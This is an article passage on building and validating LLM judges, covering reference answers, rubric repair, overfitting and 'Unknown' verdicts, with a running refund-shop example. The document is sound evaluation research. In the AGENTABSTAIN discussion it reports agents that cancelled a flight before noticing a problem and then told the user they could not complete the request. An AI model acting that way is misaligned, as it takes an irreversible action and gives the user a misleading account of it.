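A correct reference answer helps most when the judge couldn't have answered the question on its own. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The researchers excluded the 14% without a clear majority for correct or incorrect, and had five of the models grade the rest. The judges graded with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

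The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts for three of the judges.

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
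| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Even the small Qwen model, when given a human-written reference, agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without one. Newer models can answer more of the questions, but a team usually builds a test because its product sometimes gets things wrong, and a judge based on a similar model may fail on the same items.

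A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. Krumdick and colleagues also compared references on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa averaged 0.69 across the judges with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Using an answer to an unrelated question as the reference didn't lower kappa, which averaged 0.50.

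Unchecked references are often wrong. Of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues greatly reduced GPT-4's grading failures by giving it solutions it had written separately, but a team that copies this method should have an expert check the solutions first. Even checked references may cause problems if the judge wrote them, because the judges were more likely to wrongly pass their own answers when they used their own references.

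This method works only when somebody knows the right answer in advance. The shop can write "the postcode on this account is different, so the agent should refuse the refund" for a test conversation, but writing a note like that for every live customer would require the shop to do the judge's work itself.

### One criterion per call, and checks in code

Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension, and Han and Kim report that Huynh and colleagues found that separate calls per criterion tend to help. When Han and Kim instead split the instructions for grading news summaries into smaller criteria within a single prompt, agreement with human experts fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. The benefit of separate calls may therefore come from keeping the verdicts independent. With separate calls, a rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls per transcript.

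A team can also use code to check part of a criterion. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents recognise when they shouldn't act, such as when a customer's instructions conflict. For tasks that would change something, code checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message declines the task or asks for clarification. An agent that should have held back passes only if it didn't make the call and its final message declined or asked for clarification. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing a problem, then told the user they couldn't complete the request. A judge that read only the final message could pass those agents.

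The refund shop could divide the work the same way. Code can confirm that the check came before the refund, which would remove one way for the judge to misread the log. When the agent read the account record itself, the judge would still decide whether the agent had compared the right details.

Code helps only if it can test what the criterion measures. Han and Kim had a language model try to match 75 criteria to four checks, which tested for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with the source. The model found no match for any of the criteria.

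### Automatic prompt optimisation

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program to run most of the revision loop. The program generates variants of the prompt, scores each against the expert labels, and generates new variants from the best one. This takes far less human time, but the more variants the program tries, the more likely it is to choose one that scored well by chance.

The winning prompt's score on the development set tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts each agree with the experts on 85% of all transcripts. On a development set of 40 transcripts, the highest score will average about 95% if the prompts make independent errors. The gap would be smaller in practice because variants of one prompt usually repeat many of the same errors, but a program may also try far more than 20 prompts.

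An optimiser may also add a rule that fits the labels but that no expert would accept. An expert should read the winning prompt before the team uses it, because the prompt defines what counts as good work.

Rewriting a prompt without labels seems to achieve little. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite each of their rubrics once for clarity, without seeing any grades, and agreement with humans changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. This experiment didn't test an optimiser that uses expert labels, which has much more information to work with.

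### Rescaling scores

If a judge ranks items well but grades them all too low, the team can adjust the judge's scores instead of its prompt. A linear rescaling replaces each score x with a + bx, where a and b are chosen to best fit a small set of human ratings.

Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on versions of Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 that they had trained on human ratings and preferences. They fitted separate values for each criterion. The table shows the correlation with human ratings on the remaining items.

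| Judge | No rescaling | 10 rated items | 40 items | 80 items | 160 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.154 | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.150 |

With 80 items or fewer, rescaling made both judges worse. With 160, it slightly improved Sarvam-M but didn't help Gemma 3. Small samples give unreliable values of a and b. Each criterion had its own pair, so a bad fit changed how scores on one criterion compared with scores on another.

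However, correlation doesn't measure the main benefit of rescaling. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged but can greatly increase the number of exact matches, as it did on the learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch studied. Rescaling is therefore worth trying when the judge's scores are too high or too low by a steady amount and the team has at least 100 or so rated items, but it can't fix a judge that ranks items in the wrong order.

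### Repairing a rubric without expert labels

Expert labels are expensive, so it would be useful if several judges could find and repair vague criteria without them. Han and Kim tested this with three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on three datasets that already had human labels: news summaries in SummEval, medical replies in HealthBench and chat replies in USR. A language model split the SummEval and USR rubrics into smaller criteria. Together with HealthBench's 34 criteria, which were left unchanged, this gave 75 criteria.

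The five judges graded a fifth of the articles and conversations on every criterion. Han and Kim then selected the criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to five for each quality being graded and never more than half. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote these 23 criteria without access to any human labels. It used the disputed items, the judges' explanations and, where possible, examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

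Almost any edit might help, so Han and Kim had the same model rewrite 23 of the other criteria in the same way for comparison. The judges then graded the remaining items with the original rubric, the two edited versions and three others. The experiment took 129,770 requests.

Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For summaries, they measured agreement with experts with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that the judge and the experts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table gives the change from the original rubric, with 95% intervals.

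| Dataset | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), Kendall's tau |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003), macro F1 |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023), Spearman's rank correlation |

On the summaries, repairing the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with one another but no more with the experts. Editing other criteria instead barely changed agreement among the judges, so the choice of criteria mattered. But on all three datasets, the judges agreed better with humans when those other criteria were edited than when the disputed ones were repaired, though each difference was small enough to be chance.

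The interval for SummEval is also consistent with a small real change. A rise of 0.021 in tau would mean that the judges agreed with the experts on the ranking of roughly one more pair in a hundred. Han and Kim didn't test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so the result doesn't show that the repair had no effect on agreement with experts.

The other datasets were a weaker test of the idea. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the graded items, and agreement with physicians fell, but not significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities. Each criterion was also rewritten only once, by a model from the same family as three of the judges.

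This is probably because the judges' disagreement shows where a criterion is vague but not what the experts mean by it. Suppose five judges split over whether a matching email address is enough to verify a customer. The editing model sees both arguments and writes "one matching detail is enough". All five judges now agree with one another but not with the managers, who want two details. A single transcript labelled by the managers could have prevented the mistake.

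Mukherjee and colleagues also found evidence that agreement among judges is a poor target. Five LLM judges and three people rated how natural answers sounded in eight Indian languages. The judges' scores correlated with one another almost as closely as the people's did (0.356 and 0.357), but the average correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.207. The gap was much smaller when they rated whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, with a correlation of 0.418 between judges and people and 0.474 between people.

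### When dropping disputed criteria raises agreement

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, used the same signal with more success, but they removed disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. For each criterion, they counted the outputs on which all the judges agreed and estimated how reliably judges could apply it:

score = (1 + outputs with unanimous verdicts) / (2 + all outputs)

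If the judges agreed on 17 of 20 outputs, the score would be 18/22, or 0.82, and if they agreed on 15, it would be 0.73. The strictest version kept only criteria that scored at least 0.80 and took the majority verdict on each. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this raised agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, from 0.604 to 0.743.

This result and Han and Kim's can both be true because the two methods change different things. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. The judges match the experts on 90% of items for six clear criteria and on 60% for four disputed ones, so overall agreement is 78%. Dropping the disputed criteria raises agreement to 90% without changing any of the judges' verdicts.

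Suppose a model instead rewrites the four disputed criteria so that all the judges interpret them the same way. If its wording happens to match the experts' interpretation on two of them, agreement with the experts on those two might rise to 90%. If it doesn't match on the other two, agreement there might fall to 30%. The average for the four would still be 60% and overall agreement 78%, even though the judges now agree with one another much more.

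The gain from dropping criteria also depends on which ones the team can do without. The filter removed more than half of the criteria on two sets of finance tasks, though the results for the legal tasks don't include the number kept. The shop can't drop the identity check just because judges find it hard to grade.

On the legal tasks, agreement among judges also correlated only weakly with their agreement with humans (0.127 across criteria). The judges passed 56% to 63% of items, while humans passed 47%, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't fully remove this gap.

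A team could use the judges' disagreements to decide which criteria its experts should look at first. Han and Kim recommend doing this and using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to settle what each criterion means. This method will miss criteria on which all the judges make the same mistake, so the experts should also label some items from the criteria on which the judges agree.

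### Overfitting to the development set

Every revision makes the development set a less reliable measure of the judge. The team chose each new wording because it corrected the judge's verdicts on particular transcripts, so the judge will usually do better on those transcripts than on new ones. This can happen even without an optimiser, if someone keeps adding exceptions until the judge agrees with every expert label.

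A useful test for a new rule is whether the experts would have accepted it before seeing the transcript that prompted it. "The check must come before the refund" passes, but "A reply that mentions a delivery delay doesn't need a second detail" probably doesn't, even if it would fix a disagreement.

Before running the judge on the held-out set, the team should save the final prompt, model version and settings, and decide what result it would accept. Han and Kim similarly finalized all their rubrics, settings and tests before extracting the human labels for the items in their final comparison.

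Suppose version 3 fails 44 of the 50 bad transcripts in the shop's held-out set and passes 46 of the 50 good ones. Overall agreement is 90%, down from 96% on the development set. The true-fail rate is 88%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 94%. The 88% meets SkillsMP's minimum of 80%, but the judge's real rate could be below that minimum.

If the shop decides this isn't good enough, it can read the held-out disagreements and revise the prompt again. Those 100 transcripts then become part of the development set, and the shop needs new labelled transcripts for the next final check.

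### Changes that require a new check

The held-out result applies to one judge model, with one prompt, grading one version of the product. A new judge model needs a new check, even if it scores higher on general benchmarks. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that companies can update models behind the same interface, so the judge may also change without the team's knowledge. The team should use a fixed version if the provider offers one. It can also rerun the same labelled transcripts every few weeks and check whether more verdicts change than normally do between identical runs.

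Changing the provider or the way it delivers the model can also affect the judge's output. Han and Kim sent their requests through batch services, which process many requests together at a lower price. On Google's service, one setting for the required output format worked in all 20 test requests sent normally, but in none of the 20 sent as a batch. The problem was visible only in outputs more complex than a score alone. Han and Kim had already replaced one Gemini model for failing their format check when they found that the batch service was responsible. A provider change therefore calls for testing every output format in use, as well as the judge's agreement with the experts.

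After changing the rubric, the team has to check the labels as well as the judge. If the shop starts requiring three matching details, some transcripts that the managers passed should now fail. Editing one criterion can also affect the judge's verdicts on others if all the criteria are in the same prompt.

Old transcripts are enough to detect a change in the judge, but not to check its accuracy on a new version of the product. A new support agent may make mistakes that the old transcripts don't contain, or make the same mistakes sound more convincing. The managers need to label a fresh sample of its conversations, including enough failures to measure the true-fail rate again.

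## Whether an Unknown verdict prevents unsupported grades

Revising a criterion can settle how a judge should read the evidence, but it can't supply missing evidence. If the shop's software leaves the tool log out of the prompt, the third version of the identity criterion is as hard to grade as the first. The Unknown verdict is meant for transcripts that lack the evidence a criterion requires. The case for it rests partly on logic and partly on how judges use it.

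### Why a judge limited to pass or fail has to guess

When a transcript doesn't settle the criterion, a judge limited to pass or fail has to give an unsupported grade, however capable the model is. A better model may guess right more often, perhaps by relying on how often agents run the check, but it still has no evidence about this customer. Its explanation may note that the log is missing, but that doesn't help if the shop counts only the verdicts.

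The shop could keep two verdicts by changing the criterion to "the transcript shows that the agent verified the customer". A missing log would then be a legitimate reason to fail, which suits a shop that wants proof for every refund. But transcripts would fail both when the agent skipped the check and when the log was lost, so a manager couldn't tell from the verdict whether to fix the agent or the software.

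### Two errors and their denominators

An Unknown option lets the judge avoid unsupported grades, but it also lets the judge avoid grading items that the evidence does settle. A team needs a rate for each error:

unsupported-grade rate = items the judge passes or fails but experts mark Unknown / all items experts mark Unknown

needless-Unknown rate = items the judge marks Unknown but experts pass or fail / all items experts pass or fail

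Suppose the managers label 200 transcripts using exactly the material the judge receives. They can grade 160 and mark the other 40 Unknown. The table shows four possible judges.

| Judge | Unsupported grades | Needless Unknowns | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer only pass or fail | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 160 (0%) | 100% |
| Uses Unknown selectively | 10 of 40 (25%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 81% |
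| Uses Unknown freely | 2 of 40 (5%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 49% |
| Always answers Unknown | 0 of 40 (0%) | 160 of 160 (100%) | 0% |

The last judge never gives an unsupported grade but is useless, so both rates are needed to evaluate a judge. The denominators matter too. The second judge's ten unsupported grades are 25% of the transcripts missing their log, but only 5% of all 200 transcripts. That 5% would double if twice as many transcripts lost their log, even if the judge behaved the same way.

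Neither rate includes wrong passes and fails on items the experts could grade. The team still needs the true-pass and true-fail rates for those.

### Four reasons a judge might not give a grade

A bare "Unknown" can cover several situations that call for different responses.

| Reason | Example from the refund shop | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The prompt contains the messages but not the tool log | Add the log |
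| Conflicting evidence | The identity tool reports a match, but the account record shows a different postcode | Find out which record is right, or have a manager decide |
| The criterion doesn't apply | The customer asked about delivery times and never requested a refund | Leave the item out of the pass rate, or write a rule for it |
| The judge's own inability | The log is there, but the judge can't interpret its format | Use a stronger judge or a person |

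Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that a system can often fix a lack of evidence by retrieving more, while conflicting evidence may already be complete. More retrieval won't help a judge that already has both conflicting records and picks one.

An Unknown caused by the judge's own inability is different because an expert could grade the item from the same transcript. It counts as needless, even though it may be better than a wrong grade. Comparing the judge's Unknowns with how hard experts find each item can help identify these cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) let both physicians and LLM judges answer "Abstain" when rating clinical answers, and calculated their abstention rates at four levels of difficulty based on physicians' ratings. A judge that abstains mostly on questions physicians find hard may be reaching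 the limits of its knowledge. But the abstention rate alone can't show whether the judge lacked knowledge or the question came with too little evidence, and physicians sometimes abstain for either reason too.

Some prompts use one option for both missing evidence and questions that don't apply. On criteria with graded levels, Rao and Callison-Burch offered Jev and the language models "Cannot assess / not applicable". One criterion was whether a chatbot recovered from its errors, which makes little sense if it made none. On that criterion, Jev chose a level for only eight dialogues. This doesn't show whether Jev can detect missing evidence, since a model could learn to identify irrelevant questions without learning to identify incomplete transcripts.

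### Wording that separates the reasons

Most of the evidence on how judges use options like "Unknown" comes from fact-checking, where the judge compares a claim with a set of passages rather than a criterion with a transcript. "Supported" and "refuted" correspond roughly to pass and fail. Xu's main dataset, AVeriTeC, contains real claims that fact-checking organisations investigated. It also has labels for insufficient evidence and conflicting evidence.

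Even with these four labels, the prompt's definitions can change which one is correct. In Xu's prompt, a claim is "conflicting" if the evidence supports some parts of it and refutes others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) also uses AVeriTeC, but its prompt treats a claim with one refuted part as refuted. That prompt reserves "conflicting" for passages that support and contradict the same assertion, with nothing, such as a later correction, to resolve the disagreement. It also states that "missing or partial evidence is NEI, not CONFLICTING", where NEI stands for "not enough information".

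The two prompts produced very different results on claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting. Pavlíček and colleagues' four judges returned "conflicting" on seven, one, one and none of 45 such claims, while four judges with Xu's prompt returned it on 37% to 72% of 150. The models and samples also differed, but Pavlíček's narrower definition probably explains some of the gap, because under it a judge should call a half-true claim refuted. A team therefore has to define each option as its experts do, or the verdicts of a judge that follows the prompt won't match the labels.

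For the refund shop, the options might read:

> PASS: A record in the transcript shows that the criterion is met.
>
> FAIL: A record shows it is not met, or the log is marked complete and contains no sign of the required step.
>
> MISSING EVIDENCE: The material supplied doesn't show whether the criterion is met. Name the record that would. The agent's own statement that it did something is not a record.
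>
> CONFLICTING EVIDENCE: One record supports a pass and another supports a fail, and nothing supplied shows which is right. Quote both.
>
> NOT APPLICABLE: The situation the criterion covers did not arise. Explain why.
>
> CANNOT JUDGE: The relevant record is present, but you can't interpret it. Describe the difficulty.

Under the second half of the FAIL rule, the judge should fail the agent when the complete log contains no check, because that means the agent didn't run one. If the log is cut off or missing, the agent may still have run a check. The judge can tell these cases apart only if the shop's software marks whether the log is complete.

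This wording is only a starting point, and the shop has to test it against its managers' labels. Having six options also gives the judge more ways to choose wrongly. A shop that would respond to all four kinds of Unknown in the same way could use a single Unknown option and ask the judge to give the reason in its explanation.

### What changed when judges could answer "conflicting"

Xu measured how often a judge picks a side when it shouldn't. The test set had 285 AVeriTeC claims: 150 with conflicting evidence, 35 with insufficient evidence, and 100 with evidence that clearly supported or refuted the claim. The judges received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a failed search couldn't explain their mistakes.

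The first judge was a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini that decided by majority vote. Xu ran it once with the options "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", and once with "conflicting" added.

| Panel's options | Picks a side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Without "conflicting" | 88.7% | 95% |
| With "conflicting" | 18.7% | 78% |

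The panel picked a side on 133 of the 150 conflicting claims without the "conflicting" option and on 28 with it. With the option, it also wrongly answered "conflicting" on 17 of the 100 one-sided claims. Similarly, an Unknown option reduces unsupported grades but adds needless Unknowns.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of claim is. Over half of Xu's test set was conflicting, but the AVeriTeC development set of 500 claims had only 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. If the panel's rates stayed the same there, the new option would prevent about 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and lose about 73 correct verdicts on one-sided claims. The drop from 88.7% to 18.7% in one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims is therefore not enough to show that the option is worthwhile, though a team might still accept the trade-off if a wrongly decided claim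 does far more harm than an undecided one.

Besides adding the "conflicting" label, the second prompt listed four conditions for using it, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three examples, all with "conflicting" as the answer. The drop therefore reflects both the availability of the option and the strong encouragement to use it.

Majority voting hid some of the conflicts that individual judges had found. Of the 28 remaining errors, 27 had votes from all three judges. All three picked the same side in 14 of these, and in the other 13 the majority outvoted a judge that hadn't picked a side. When Xu let the panel pick a side only if no judge answered "conflicting", the error rate on conflicting claims fell from 18.7% to 10%, but accuracy on one-sided claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

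A confidence threshold would not have replaced the option. The panel's confidence averaged 90% when it wrongly picked a side on a conflicting claim, and 93% when it was right on a one-sided claim. One conflicting claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but raised a possible problem for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with 96% confidence.

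### How much depends on the instructions

Xu then tested four newer models as individual judges: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. With the full prompt, they still picked a side on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. Xu also tried two shorter prompts to measure how much the instructions had helped. One kept a definition of "conflicting" and the warning not to reduce it to "refutes", but dropped the four conditions and the examples. The other listed the four options with only a few words on each.

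| Judge | Full instructions | Definition and warning | Names with a brief gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | about 34% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 62% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 47% | 59% |

When the prompt only named the "Unknown" option, every judge still picked a side on about six in ten conflicting claims. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, adding a definition and a warning produced nearly all the improvement that the full instructions did. Mistral Small 4 got part of its improvement from the definition and warning and the rest from the conditions and examples. Nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's improvement came from the conditions and examples.

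Likewise, adding "Unknown" to a list of permitted answers may do much less to prevent unsupported grades than defining when to use it and forbidding a guess. However, Xu varied the instructions only for the "conflicting" verdict, so the size of the effect may be different for missing evidence.

Xu is inconsistent about how the full instructions affected wrong "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims. In the reported changes, these verdicts fell by 2 to 15 percentage points with the briefest prompt, so the full instructions produced more of them, but Xu claims elsewhere that they produced fewer. The reported changes are easier to believe, because a judge told to prefer one answer will probably give it more often on all types of claims. Mistral wrongly answered "conflicting" on 18% of one-sided claims with the full instructions. Subtracting the reported 15 points gives 3% with the briefest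 prompt.

### How often judges pick a side without enough evidence

The 35 claims with insufficient evidence are the closest match to a refund transcript without its log. Xu also ran the judges on VitaminC-Mixed, a set of 250 claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia, 50 of them with insufficient evidence. The table shows how often each judge, given the full prompt, ruled for or against a claim despite insufficient evidence.

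| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting (150 claims) | AVeriTeC, insufficient (35) | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting (100) | VitaminC-Mixed, insufficient (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 36% | 48% |

A judge with only "supports" and "refutes" would, by definition, have picked a side on every insufficient claim. So the other options prevented 71% to 91% of unsupported verdicts on AVeriTeC and 52% to 62% on VitaminC-Mixed. Part of this reduction came from "conflicting", which a judge can also return on an insufficient claim. Of the 35 insufficient claims, the older panel answered "not enough information" on 24 and "conflicting" on five, and picked a side on six.

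With only 35 claims, the figures are rough. The 95% interval is 3% to 22% for GPT-5.6 Terra's 9%, and 16% to 45% for gpt-oss-120b's 29%. No judge was consistently best, since the model with the lowest rate on the conflicting claims in VitaminC-Mixed had the highest rate on those in AVeriTeC.

Xu calls all these rates lower bounds because the prompt pushed the judges so hard towards "conflicting". This makes sense for the conflicting claims but not for the insufficient ones. The prompt gave "not enough information" a single line, with no warning or example. Better instructions might well reduce those errors, so 48% is not necessarily the best a judge can do.

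Pavlíček and colleagues found similar rates on other AVeriTeC claims with four open models as judges: Qwen 3.5 in two sizes, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. On 45 claims with insufficient evidence, each model answered "not enough information" 33 to 42 times. The other 7% to 27% of answers could include "conflicting" verdicts and unusable replies, so the rate of unsupported verdicts may be lower.

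### Judges that recognised a conflict and still picked a side

A judge might pick a side because it overlooks the opposing evidence. Xu tested this by giving each judge the same claim and evidence again in a new conversation, with no mention of verdicts. The judge had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra had picked one side on 44 conflicting claims, but it found both sides in 29 of them (66%). Claude Sonnet 5 found both in 28 of its 45 (62%). On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, the two models reported two sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. So in about two thirds of their errors on conflicting claims, these judges could find and quote the evidence against their own verdict.

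The other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral, failed a check that Xu had set in advance. A judge had to find both sides in at least 70% of the claims it had itself called conflicting, and these two found both in only 56% and 54%. Their results therefore don't show whether they recognised the conflicts. Even the results of the two that passed are limited, because a direct question about opposing evidence may lead a judge to notice something it had missed when choosing a verdict.

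In a second test, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received its own list before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33, and its list included opposing evidence for 23.

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges, but not always by making them better at telling conflicting claims from one-sided ones. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more one-sided ones. The share of conflicting claims on which gpt-oss-120b picked a side fell from 48% to 39%, with no increase in wrong "conflicting" verdicts. Mistral didn't improve. A team that adds a step like this to its prompt should measure both kinds of error, or it may mistake a general shift towards caution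 for better judgment.

The same probe didn't test whether judges also recognise missing evidence before ignoring it, because Xu never asked them whether the evidence was sufficient. The judges reported two-sided evidence for only 6% to 14% of the claims with insufficient evidence, so they rarely mistook missing evidence for two-sided evidence.

Xu mentions one possible reason why judges avoid both "conflicting" and "not enough information", taken from the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Training and benchmarks often give an admission of uncertainty the same score as a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing. Xu had no way to test this explanation.

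### Whether the "correct" verdicts were correct

All of Xu's error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and the "conflicting" label may not be reliable. Xu began a human check in which two reviewers applied the same written rules to 20 claims, choosing from five possible answers. They gave the same answer on only ten claims. One reviewer considered three claims truly conflicting and the other reviewer considered two different claims truly conflicting. Xu never completed the full check and makes no claim about how often people would agree that a judge was wrong.

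The VitaminC-Mixed conflicts have a different weakness. They combine sentences from before and after an edit to a Wikipedia article, so some are old and new versions of the same fact. If the claim is about a particular date, choosing the version that matches that date is correct.

Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, but the disagreement suggests that some of the judges' "errors" were reasonable readings. This disagreement matters less for the comparison between prompts, because Xu scored each judge against the same labels every time. There is no such check for the insufficient claims. People may agree more easily about missing evidence, but a team can only find out by having two experts label the same items.

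### What judges do when researchers remove the evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues avoided some of this dependence on labels by controlling whether the judges received the relevant evidence. They gave their judges 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with a set of passages, usually eight. In one condition, the set included the evidence annotators had collected for the claim. In the other, every passage came from a different claim on a similar topic. They instructed the judges to use only the passages and not their own knowledge.

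Without the annotated evidence, the smaller Qwen judge (9 billion parameters) still called 43 of the 300 claims supported, refuted or conflicting (14%), and the larger one (27 billion) did so for 21 (7%). The larger judge also answered "not enough information" far more often when the evidence was there, so its lower rate does not by itself show that it was better at recognising missing evidence.

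A correct verdict in this condition may come from memory, since the claims had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. The smaller judge's verdict matched AVeriTeC's label in 27 of its 43 cases, and the larger judge's in 17 of 21. Always giving the same verdict would have matched only 35% of the full sample, so the judges weren't just guessing. Some of the substituted passages may also have been relevant by chance. A verdict from memory is unsupported even if it is true, but one based on a relevant passage may be supported, so the 14% and 7% are not exact rates of unsupported grades.

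Memorization would be less of a problem in the refund shop, since no model has been trained on its private tool logs. A judge could still guess from what agents usually do, but it couldn't have memorized whether a particular customer passed the check. Removing logs from the shop's transcripts would therefore give a cleaner test than removing evidence from public claims.

The same two judges did worse when they had some relevant evidence but not enough. On the 45 claims that AVeriTeC labels as having too little evidence, the smaller judge gave a verdict other than "not enough information" 27% of the time and the larger one 16%, about twice their rates with unrelated passages. The samples differ, and 45 claims is a small number, but the result is plausible. A transcript that includes "Thanks, you're verified" is easier to mistake for proof of an identity check than one that never mentions identity.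 A team that tests its judge only on transcripts with all the relevant evidence removed may underestimate how often the judge will err when some of it remains.

Requiring quotations helped only a little. Pavlíček and colleagues also built a procedure in which two model calls proposed quotations for or against the claim, and code confirmed that the quotations existed. Another call then judged what each quotation established, without knowing which side had proposed it. With the smaller model in every role, this procedure reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims presented without their evidence, compared with 43 for the single judge. Using the larger model for the last step reduced the number to 25.

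One of those verdicts concerned the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage from an unrelated case mentioned "a prank website called React 365", and the procedure took this as proof that the claim was a hoax. The quotation was genuine but irrelevant, and both single judges correctly answered "not enough information". Asking a judge to cite the tool log has the same weakness, because the judge might cite a real identity check for a different customer.

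### Evidence from models that answer questions

Research on question answering also gives reason to doubt that models decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included questions with no known answer, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training in reasoning made models worse at it. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

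These models were answering questions, not grading someone else's work, so their error rates don't carry over to judges. A judge's task is also easier in one respect, because its prompt can list "Unknown" as a permitted verdict and define when to use it. But the results are a reason not to assume a newer or more capable model will use the option well.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments had the same judge grade the same items with and without an Unknown option, which would be a direct test. Xu compared prompts with and without "conflicting", but both versions offered "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues changed the evidence and the models but kept the same four verdicts. One version of Jev could answer "not applicable", but Rao and Callison-Burch never ran that version with the option removed.

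Another version of Jev, which couldn't abstain, was significantly more accurate on four of the seven datasets with graded levels. This is weak evidence about the effect of allowing abstention, because that version also chose its level differently, by rounding an average over the levels instead of taking the most probable one. The accuracy figures also excluded items on which a judge abstained.

The comparison is needed mainly to measure how the Unknown option affects items that have enough evidence to grade. Suppose the shop has 100 complete transcripts that its managers can grade. With only pass or fail available, the judge grades 88 correctly and 12 incorrectly. With Unknown added, it changes ten of those grades to Unknown and leaves the rest the same. All ten Unknowns are needless because the managers can grade every transcript. If they replace nine wrong grades and one correct one, the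 shop avoids nine errors and loses one correct grade. If they replace nine correct grades and one wrong one, it loses nine correct grades to avoid one error.

The shop can run this test with the labels it already has. To measure unsupported grades, it needs copies of the same transcripts with the logs removed. It also needs some with only part of the log removed, since partial evidence may mislead the judge more often. As with any prompt change, it should run each version twice to allow for variation between runs.

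## When judges answer Unknown on items they could grade

A judge may answer "Unknown" on a refund transcript that any manager could grade, even with the full tool log in its prompt. Sometimes it can't work out the answer, and sometimes it could have, but having "Unknown" as an option made it easy to stop early. In other cases the judge did give a grade, but the software that processes its reply replaced the grade with "Unknown". The best evidence on the effect of offering "Unknown" comes from an experiment in which language models answered the same questions with and without that option.

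### What adding "Unknown" did to logic questions

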